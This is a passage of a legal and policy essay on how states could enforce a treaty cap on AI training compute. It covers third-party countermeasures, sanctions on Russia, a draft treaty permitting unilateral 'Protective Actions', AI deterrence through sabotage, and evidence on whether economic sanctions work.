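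At Britain's suggestion, the Commission replaced the draft with the present Article 54. The article preserves the right of states covered by Article 48 to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. The Commission described the existing practice as "limited and rather embryonic".

*Third-party countermeasures* (Dawidowicz, 2015) argued that the International Law Commission had underestimated the practice of states imposing penalties for violations that did not directly harm them. Its main example is Syria. From 2011 many governments froze the assets of President Assad and the Syrian central bank, and the Arab League suspended Syria's membership. In September 2012 sixty states welcomed the sanctions and urged others to follow. Dawidowicz considers some of these measures unlawful unless an excuse applies. The governments justified them by Syria's own grave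 violations. He concludes that the measures were third-party countermeasures, whatever the governments called them, because he sees no other excuse that fits.

He admits that states rarely use the term and that some contradict themselves. Tanzania told the UN that countermeasures threatened small and weak states, but by his account it had taken third-party countermeasures against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe.

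Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, replies that this evidence can't establish a customary rule. Such a rule needs both a general practice and a belief among states that the law permits it. That belief can sometimes be inferred from the practice itself if it is uniform and unambiguous, but the practice of imposing sanctions is neither. Sanctions come mostly from Western states, which punish some violations and overlook similar ones. Many sanctions are also retorsion, meaning they break no obligation to the target, so they aren't evidence that countermeasures are lawful.

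Governments that impose sanctions also tend to talk as if they were using retorsion. The United States invokes its sovereign right to choose its trading partners. When Iran sued over US sanctions, the United States relied on a security exception in a 1955 treaty between the two countries. The EU's top court used a similar clause to uphold sanctions on the Russian oil company Rosneft. In Hofer's view, inferring the legal belief from the sanctions themselves counts the same evidence twice.

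Hofer has the better argument, because Dawidowicz assumes that governments thought their measures needed an excuse. The governments may have considered the measures lawful anyway or, as Jackson and Paddeu point out, accepted the risk that they were unlawful.

But opinion is shifting. Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Costa Rica, Italy and, since April 2024, the Netherlands have endorsed third-party countermeasures in some form. France rejected them in 2019, and in 2022 Canada found too little evidence to support them in cyberspace. Hofer concludes that customary law does not yet permit them, while Jackson and Paddeu call the law uncertain.

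Even supporters of such penalties would find them hard to justify for breaches of an AI cap. Poland and Ireland were thinking mainly of breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression, and Dawidowicz writes of "gross and systematic" violations. A cap binds only the states that accepted it, and exceeding it by 40 per cent is far less serious than invading a neighbour.

### Russia's frozen reserves

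If governments were ever going to openly claim a right to penalize a state that had not directly harmed them, Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the likely occasion. In March 2022, 141 states deplored the invasion in the UN General Assembly. Western governments had already frozen the Russian central bank's reserves, most of which are at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium.

Lawyers disagree about whether the freeze needed a legal justification. A state's property is normally immune from seizure by foreign courts. Some argue that this immunity doesn't cover government orders, which would make the freeze retorsion. Others find it odd that a minister could freeze property that a judge can't. The G7 governments never called the freeze a countermeasure.

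Confiscation would be harder to defend. In late 2023 the United States tried to avoid the question of whether states that were not directly harmed may act, by arguing that allies who had "bankrolled" Ukraine's economy and military were themselves injured. Jackson and Paddeu take no position on whether this argument is convincing. It would oddly allow a state to acquire the right to punish an aggressor by sending money to the victim.

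The EU has kept looking for ways around the problem. In 2024 it took the profits Euroclear earned on frozen Russian assets and used them to support about $50 billion in G7 loans to Ukraine. In December 2025 it used emergency economic powers to ban the return of the assets to Russia indefinitely, so that the freeze no longer depended on a unanimous vote every six months. A week later its leaders failed to agree on using the assets to finance a loan to Ukraine, a plan Belgium had resisted for fear of being held liable. They decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit. They reserved a right to use the Russian assets for repayment, in accordance with international law, but did not specify which rule would allow it.

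The legal scholar Ingrid Brunk, whom Hofer cites, reads too much into states' reluctance to confiscate Russian assets when she treats it as evidence that they think the law forbids it. Governments also feared Russian retaliation and a loss of investors' trust. And the reluctance is weak evidence of who may take countermeasures, because confiscation is so hard to reverse that it might not qualify as a countermeasure even if Ukraine itself carried it out.

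The EU's ban on Russian airlines is a clearer test. The Chicago Convention lets a state close its airspace in an emergency, but not to one country's aircraft alone. Russia has complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization. When Hofer was writing, EU members had not defended the ban before that organization as a third-party countermeasure.

### Can C help A without imposing its own penalty?

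C might prefer to leave the decision to A and offer support. Jackson and Paddeu examine what a state with no right of its own to take countermeasures may do for an injured state. If C stops promised chip sales, either in coordination with A or as part of a single joint operation, C has broken its own promise, and A's excuse doesn't cover that breach.

A's request wouldn't change this. Costa Rica has proposed that an injured state should be able to ask others to take countermeasures for it, much as a country under attack can ask its allies to fight. Jackson and Paddeu reject the comparison because all states already have a legal interest in the ban on force, and the victim's request limits when they may act on it. But a request can't create a right that C lacks. They compare this to contract law, where a supplier may not break its contract with a customer merely because that customer has cheated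 someone else.

C could lend A a team of customs officers. If they worked entirely under A's direction, their acts would legally be A's. But states rarely give up that much control, and B might still regard C as involved.

Helping another state enforce its penalties is the most practical option, but its legality is the least settled. Suppose C gives A technical help in tracing smuggled chips. Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. If A's embargo is a lawful countermeasure, C does not seem to be assisting a wrongful act.

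Jackson and Paddeu find this plausible but not conclusive, because international law tolerates countermeasures without encouraging them and reserves them for states with a particular connection to the breach. They give the example of a mother who diverts a runaway train away from her daughter, killing two other children. Even if the law excuses the mother, a stranger may have no right to help her divert the train.

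By helping A, C also risks being responsible for assisting a breach. If A has misread the word "training", its embargo is wrongful, and C can't argue that the embargo would have been lawful if C had imposed it, because C made B the same promise to sell chips.

One good reason to let allies help is that a small country can rarely put enough pressure on a large one by itself. But the small country would probably need help from another large country, which could use the small one's injury as a pretext to pursue its own quarrel.

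### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has given itself a legal right to respond on behalf of its members. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. China put this kind of pressure on Lithuania, blocking its goods after it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in 2021. Member governments decide by qualified majority whether there has been coercion. If talks fail, the European Commission can impose tariffs, restrict exports or investment, or exclude foreign firms from public contracts.

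Some of these responses would be retorsion. For those that break an obligation, the regulation relies on the law of countermeasures. But a countermeasure needs an earlier breach, and Jackson and Paddeu note that many forms of economic coercion are not usually considered unlawful. It is also debatable whether pressure on Lithuania injures the EU, which is a separate legal person. The EU can reasonably answer that its members have given it control of their trade policy and that Lithuania can't impose tariffs of its own. But the 2001 articles don't cover action by international organisations, so they don't confirm that answer. If the response restricts trade, the WTO's ban on unilateral retaliation may still apply.

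The instrument wouldn't let the EU punish B for exceeding a compute cap, because training a model doesn't pressure any government to change its policy. It might apply to A if A threatened tariffs on a member state that refused to join the embargo.

### What may C do?

C has several lawful options even if it isn't injured. Under Article 48, it can demand that B take the model out of use and guarantee that it won't exceed the cap again. It can refuse visas to B's officials and end voluntary research funding. It can also turn down B's extra orders for chips to replace A's, unless C's promise covers those orders. If the breach is material, C can join A in suspending the chip promise under the law of treaties, which doesn't require either state to be injured.

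Whether C may stop its promised sales as a countermeasure is debatable. Its best argument is that it is injured because the cap resembles disarmament. If that fails, C would have to rely on a third-party countermeasure. Few governments have openly endorsed these, and one would be especially doubtful for a breach this small. C has a better case for giving technical help to A's embargo, though that is also contested.

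Other steps would be unlawful. Like A, C may not respond by exceeding the cap itself. If C isn't entitled to take countermeasures, it also may not stop promised sales just because A asks, or give A monitoring data that it promised B to keep confidential.

All this assumes that B broke the cap. If B did not, C may still refuse the visas and the extra orders, but it has no ground for a countermeasure.

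## Can an AI agreement authorise single states to act, even by force?

C's rights are unclear because its treaty with A and B has no enforcement clause, so C's lawyers have to rely on the general rules. The three states could have agreed on their own rules, for example that every party may stop selling chips to a party that exceeds the cap. C would then not need to show that B's breach injured it, and A would not need to show that a total embargo was proportionate, because B accepted that penalty when it ratified the treaty. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, special rules that states have agreed on about the consequences of a breach replace the general ones between them.

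But a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it, so A couldn't use the clause to justify breaking a promise to a fourth country. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives a member's Charter duties priority over its duties under any other treaty. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

The clause wouldn't settle what "training" means either. If B's reading is right, B never exceeded the cap and A has no right to the penalty. The drafters could instead let a party act on a reasonable belief, much as the Iran snapback required only that the complaining state believe there was a breach. B would then have agreed in advance to risk an embargo for something it had not done.

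### A draft treaty with a right to strike

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than a clause on chip sales. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10^22, and confines all but small groups of AI chips to monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. They offer the draft as an illustration and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

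The draft would have prevented most of the quarrel between A and B. It defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Using an older model to write exercises for a new one doesn't optimize any parameters, so B's data generation would not count as training, though B would still have exceeded the draft's much lower limit. But the definition also covers "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from material it produces. If B had its new model write exercises, trained it on them and repeated the cycle, A could argue that the writing was part of the training.

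Article XI of the draft sets out what happens when one party suspects another of a violation. The complaining party notifies the accused, the head of the treaty's technical body and an Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions.

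Article XII lets a single party take those actions on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules or is about to. They can include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting state doesn't need the Council's permission. Its action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, it must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not seize territory or try to change the other country's government.

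Article II makes it much easier to establish that a country is trying to build superintelligence, because any development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that went 40 per cent over the limit while building a better translation tool would be assumed to have that aim, whatever it intended. Scher and colleagues use the amount of computation as a stand-in for the danger because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The tests of necessity and proportionality would still give the company some protection, but the state planning the strike would be the first to apply them.

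Other parties promise not to answer a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. Scher and colleagues recognise that a treaty could leave these provisions unstated, as similar agreements often do. They include them because they consider the threat of Protective Action essential to making the agreement work, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse.

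### When the accused sits on the Council

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, but can admit others. Under Article III, its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and no rule in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case.

Suppose Chinese intelligence detects what looks like a forbidden training run at an American laboratory. China complains on a Monday morning, which gives the United States until Tuesday evening to acknowledge the complaint and until Saturday to explain itself. The United States replies that the run was a safety test that the technical body had authorised. China doesn't believe this and asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Inspections need consensus too, and the United States refuses. China then asks the Council to find a violation, and the United States refuses again.

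Within a week, China's only remaining option is Article XII, which it could have used on the Monday if it had called the matter an emergency. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the deadlines apply only to the accused government's answers, and the Council has no deadline for its ruling.

The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that finding a violation isn't a "proactive" decision. If that's right, the draft has no voting rule for findings. Barring the accused from voting wouldn't help while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then decide alone.

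The same deadlock would protect a state that struck without good reason. If China disabled the laboratory's data centre, the Council could not condemn the action without China's consent. The United States would reply that the strike was not "measured", so the promise not to retaliate did not apply. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. China would have to stop once that body certified that the forbidden work had ended, but it could probably block the certificate.

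The procedure could work against any party other than the two Council members, since the accused would have no vote and the two members would only have to agree with each other. Either member could block action, as any of the five permanent members can in the UN Security Council.

However, the draft relies less on findings than this suggests. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve in writing before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, so if they disagree, the run doesn't start. The deadlock matters for runs that a government hides or carries out in open defiance of the inspectors. Even then, the American and Chinese governments each receive everything the technical body knows and continue to gather their own intelligence, so they may have good evidence without an inspection.

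The paper's challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule is untested. Still, an AI treaty with a larger council could copy it if the United States and China would accept being outvoted.

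### Settling the authority beforehand

A treaty can separate the question of whether a state broke the rules from how much retaliation it must bear, as the World Trade Organization was designed to do. If the losing government doesn't comply with a ruling, the winner asks the members for permission to retaliate. They can refuse only by consensus, so the winner would have to agree to the refusal. If the loser objects to the amount, an arbitrator caps the retaliation at the level of the trade harm.

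An arbitrator can estimate lost sales of soybeans or aircraft, but there is no comparable figure for the danger of an oversized model. The parties to an AI treaty could instead agree on a penalty rate in advance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, was meant to deduct 1.3 times a country's excess emissions from its next allowance. At that rate, on A's reading of "training", B's excess of 4×10^24 FLOP would reduce the limit for its next model by 5.2×10^24, to 4.8×10^24. A fixed rate would avoid disputes about proportionality, but B could escape the deduction by leaving the treaty, as Canada left Kyoto.

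The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can vote by majority to penalise a breach, as they did with Syria, and can also refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that their own Council's recommendations could also go to the UN. A referral would make it harder for B to dismiss the finding as A's opinion, but a permanent member of the Security Council could still veto sanctions.

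A simpler approach is to base penalties on a fact that nobody can dispute, such as whether a country has ratified the agreement. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The AI draft similarly reserves large groups of AI chips for parties. But such a rule mainly gives states a reason to join, and a state that has joined may still cheat. The Montreal parties deal with cheating separately, through a committee that investigates and a meeting of all the parties that decides.

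In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries that regulate AI to an agreed standard, much as aviation and shipping bodies check national regulators. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. A would then only need to check whether B was still certified, rather than prove what B's developers did, because B had accepted the certifier's judgement when it joined.

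Certification works best on countries that depend on the market more than the market depends on their trade. Withdrawing China's or the United States' certificate would disrupt a large part of world trade, and the certifying organisation's officials would know this when deciding whether to do it. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a more modest version in which middle powers make access to their markets conditional on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) meeting certain standards. That would at least give countries without leading AI companies some influence over those companies.

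The most direct design builds the penalty into the hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contrasts ordinary enforcement through sanctions or the Security Council with a system in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe two forms of such a system. The United States and China could install switches that let either permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep running. They left both out of their draft, which they wanted to keep to the minimum needed for deterrence. They also suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty.

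In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also propose hardware that would limit how many operations a chip can perform. They concede that some of the mechanisms, especially those that require changes to the chips, are not ready to use. Finke assumes in his analysis that no such keys exist, so a state's main reason to comply is its reputation.

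If the treaty let A switch off B's chips, A could enforce the cap without countermeasures or large numbers of customs officers. But A would still be acting on its own reading of the cap, and B would suffer the consequences at once. A might also shut down chips that B's hospitals and banks were using. Licences that need regular renewal are more reversible than a permanent switch, but they let each state that controls renewals disrupt the others' economies by refusing to renew.

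A limit built into the hardware would leave less to discretion, because engineers would have to decide in advance whether generating data counts as "training", a word negotiators can leave undefined. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes something similar for software, with states deploying AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that breaks a chosen treaty. But if A's agents learned A's reading of the treaty and B's agents learned B's, they would disagree as their governments do. The article therefore considers special rules of interpretation and bodies that could rule on disputed terms, so even this self-enforcing design may need an agreed authority.

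### Can a treaty make an attack lawful?

None of these designs requires military force, but Article XII of the draft allows it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent by the target state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

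Every party to the draft would have ratified Article XII, which might satisfy the requirement of consent, but the closest precedent is discouraging. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom promised to protect the constitutional settlement in newly independent Cyprus. Each reserved the right "to take action" alone if they could not act together. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Cyprus has always maintained that, under the UN Charter, "action" cannot include an invasion. No international court has settled the question, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus.

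Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can validly consent to an attack years in advance. Even if it can, a government that resists the attack has presumably withdrawn its consent. Article XII also allows strikes on states that never joined, which consent can't justify. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws remains a target even though it has left the treaty containing its consent.

The draft therefore relies mainly on self-defence. It cites Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and declares that the speed of AI development may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack, but far fewer accept force against a threat that may emerge later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the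 attack. The US government claimed a broader right of pre-emption in 2002, and its recent strikes on Iran have revived the dispute. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, for example, describes the 2026 attack as part of a deliberate US policy of treating the ban on force as optional.

Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were not writing about superintelligence, and the case for finding an imminent attack would be stronger if a government were about to use a superintelligent system against a rival. But the draft is mainly concerned with developers accidentally losing control of a system they meant to use peacefully, which could be terribly dangerous without being an attack by anyone.

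Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for Protective Actions. They warn that precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work. The legality of both operations is disputed, so they don't show that such actions are lawful either. Scher and colleagues also cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn. The Security Council imposed the sanctions that followed, so they are weak evidence of what a single state may do.

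A state couldn't justify a strike as a countermeasure, because countermeasures may not involve force. An arbitral tribunal applied this rule in 2007 to a dispute between Guyana and Suriname. Surinamese patrol boats had ordered an oil rig licensed by Guyana to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. The tribunal treated the order as a threat of force and rejected Suriname's defence that it was a countermeasure. If every state could use force to stop what it considered a breach, the Charter's ban on force wouldn't protect any state accused of one.

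Sabotage does not always count as force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations that only cause disruption do not amount to force, though some might be unlawful intervention. They find no general rule against cyber sabotage as such. A binding cap would weaken the claim that sabotage was unlawful intervention, and some non-forcible disruption might qualify as a countermeasure. But A would still have to call on B to comply, which is hard to reconcile with secret sabotage.

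Even if A had a right to use force, the law of armed conflict would still restrict its choice of targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) examines the question after strikes on Amazon Web Services data centres. A commercial data centre becomes a military objective only if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. Training an oversized model for a software company would not be enough in itself. Many data centres also run ordinary civilian services. The draft requires states to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but the law prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, even if the mission requires it.

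### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They assume that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project before it gave any country that control, and a government that expected this would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They also want states to make it less dangerous by discussing which projects they find threatening, agreeing on steps of escalation and letting each other verify what they are building.

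Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI lacks. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals may not be able to see the work or judge how dangerous it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this problem. Sabotage might also fail, or lead to a war that the attacker fears more than the rival's AI.

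Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states don't need an exact line. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test the limit. They still propose a line, at the point where AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, had objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks of that point, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

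The American nuclear threat shows that a vague threat can deter. But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy to argue that China would hesitate to sabotage an American AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it "hard to imagine" that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless. This is also a serious problem for Article XII, because the two countries most likely to break the draft's limits both have nuclear weapons.

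Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, criticised the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that stopping that state is self-defence. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They may be right about the politics, but self-defence in law still requires an armed attack. The ban on force is also usually considered a peremptory norm, which a few powerful states can't change by themselves.

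Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely each step of the argument is, with the United States ahead and China responding. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. The estimates are personal guesses, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

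Even if the threat works at first, it may not stay stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attacks will be left. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let a rival government watch and disrupt the project. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt to dangerous development.

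Scher then helped write the draft treaty, which keeps the threat of sabotage but makes it part of an agreed halt. Each side would know the limits and see most of the other's chips, so it would have fewer reasons to strike on a guess. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, since wary rivals won't accept a halt that nobody can enforce. The threat would still be least reliable in a dispute like A and B's. B has hidden nothing and believes it kept its promise, so it might see a threat to bomb its data centre as the first breach of the treaty.

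Two other RAND proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems that support American AI harder to disrupt, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking them. This could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also make a cap on training harder to enforce by sabotage, because a country whose AI industry can survive an attack has less reason to fear one.

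## Would a threat of unilateral sanctions be believed?

A threat to stop selling chips is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre, because carrying it out is much less likely to start a war between nuclear powers. But it may still be a bluff, because an embargo would cost A's chipmakers sales, B could retaliate, and A's government may not want to spoil its other business with B. B's leaders know this when they decide whether to exceed the cap.

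### When does a threat deter?

B has reason to keep to the cap if

(chance of detection) × (chance that sanctions follow) × (loss from sanctions) > gain from the breach.

Suppose that B would gain 100 by breaking the cap and lose 300 if sanctioned, and that monitors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If B sees an 80 per cent chance of being sanctioned once caught, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × 300 = 144, and it complies. If B puts that chance at 50 per cent, its expected loss is only 90, and it breaks the cap. The threat stops working once the chance falls below about 56 per cent, even though the sanctions would do just as much harm.

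A will impose sanctions only if the benefit it expects exceeds its own costs plus the damage from B's retaliation. Suppose A values B's return to compliance at 200, would lose 40 in sales and expects retaliation to cost another 50. Sanctions are then worthwhile only if they have more than a 45 per cent chance of working. B can make the same calculation, and will discount A's threat if the expected benefit is too small. A might still impose sanctions to warn other states, but B can't easily tell how much that warning is worth to A.

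The dispute over the word "training" makes sanctions less likely because it gives reluctant officials in A a respectable reason to wait. A's chipmakers can tell their parliament that B may be right. The lack of an agreed authority matters most in C, which has no duty to join the sanctions and can profit by selling B what A withholds. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A's government concludes B broke the cap, an 80 per cent chance that it then overcomes opposition at home, and a 70 per cent chance that C doesn't supply B instead. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, which is too low to deter B.

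Better monitoring can make up for some of this doubt. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a 37 per cent chance of sanctions would be enough. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact between the two countries doesn't need trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and its consequences are bad enough to make it irrational. But B has hidden nothing, so the doubt in its case is about what A will do.

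### What if the prize is enormous?

The example gave the breach a modest value. If B's leaders also see a 2 per cent chance that the breach will lead to an advantage worth 10,000, such as a lasting lead in the most capable AI, the expected gain rises by 200. At an 80 per cent chance of sanctions, the loss would then have to exceed 625 to deter B, more than double the original 300.

A can raise the loss only so far, because it can't cut off more trade than exists. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses a model to estimate that if the United States and China stopped trading with each other, economic activity would fall by 1.4 per cent in China and 0.6 per cent in the United States. These short-run estimates assume that 30 per cent of the lost trade is not replaced. Finke, writing about a treaty limit on training, assumes that governments would expect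 unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. If B expected even one extra percentage point of growth a year, the gain would exceed a 1.4 per cent loss within two years.

An economic penalty could still work in some cases. Exceeding the cap by 40 per cent is unlikely to win B the whole prize, and a government that fears losing control of its own AI will value the prize less. High stakes also make A's threat more believable, since A would accept greater losses to stop a rival from pulling far ahead. So B might be quite sure that A would impose the embargo and still decide that the model was worth it.

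### How often do sanctions work?

A's willingness to act depends on its chance of success. In the best-known estimate, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 successes and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4 per cent. Pape attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. He rejected eight more because the target had never made the concession demanded, six because they were trade disputes, and three because he thought they were too unclear to count.

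The two counts differ partly because the original study scored both how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and how much the sanctions had contributed. A case could therefore count as a success even if a war had produced much of the result. Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve by themselves. The dispute continued in *International Security*, which published Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His stricter test seems the right one for A, which can't send an army into a nuclear-armed B if the embargo fails. But its treatment of trade disputes may be too strict here, since a quarrel over chip sales would partly be a trade dispute.

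The later edition of the original study extended the data to 204 observations. Elliott warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases vary so much that generalising is difficult. The study's statistical models included twelve economic and political factors but explained only a small part of why some sanctions succeeded.

These counts also leave out many successes that came before any sanction began. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 37.5 per cent of the cases with a known outcome. The figure rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements are included, though in a settlement the state making the threat usually gives something up too. Of the 576 successes on this wider definition, 262 (45 per cent) came at the threat stage.

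*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) explains why threats can work so well. A government that expects sanctions to hurt too much may give in when threatened, so the governments that end up under sanctions are disproportionately those that think they can bear them. A believable threat from A may therefore keep B under the cap. But if B exceeds the cap anyway, it has probably already decided that it can live with an embargo, and imposing one is less likely to change its behavior.

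### Does it help to act together?

Morgan and colleagues found that the target gave in to 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions efforts and 31 per cent of unilateral ones. In the earlier example A needed a 45 per cent chance of success, so by these averages it would act with partners but not alone. However, the averages may overstate how much partners help, because states may find it easiest to agree on the cases they are most likely to win.

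The involvement of an international institution seems to matter more to the success of sanctions than the number of states imposing them. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that earlier research had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Only severe cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably associated with success both for threats and for sanctions already in force. Having more than one sanctioning state was not reliably associated with success in both cases. An earlier analysis by Bapat and T. Clifton Morgan, published in 2009, also found that the value of a coalition depends on whether an institution is involved and how many issues are at stake.

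An institution in these studies can keep a coalition together, which is otherwise hard, even if it is not an agreed authority with power to rule on a breach. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in 2000 that multilateral sanctions usually fail at the enforcement stage, when private firms evade them or governments drop out, rather than because the partners bargain badly. Sabatini and Isard (2025), who studied sanctions imposed without the UN, describe similar problems for officials and companies trying to coordinate across countries. So C might join A's embargo in March but enforce it only loosely by September.

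*Bystander on the Fence* (2026), an economic model applied to the 2022 sanctions on Russian oil, finds that a coalition that buys much of a country's exports can achieve results that no member could achieve alone. The same should be true of a coalition of sellers. If A and C make nearly all the advanced chips and sanction B together, B can't replace A's chips by ordering more from C.

### What the newest studies add

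The Global Sanctions Data Base is now the largest collection of cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that the number of sanctions in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in ten years. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, roughly 40 per cent ended in full or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, and the rest are still in place. Sanctions meant to change a specific policy failed more often than those with other aims unrelated to security. A sanction meant to make B count generated data towards the cap would be of this kind.

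The database's judgments of whether sanctions succeeded are based mostly on official statements, and a government that wants to end an embargo has an incentive to say it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues urge caution about such announcements when they come after many years. They also report research showing that governments are more likely to give up on trade and travel sanctions than on other kinds, and a chip embargo is a trade sanction.

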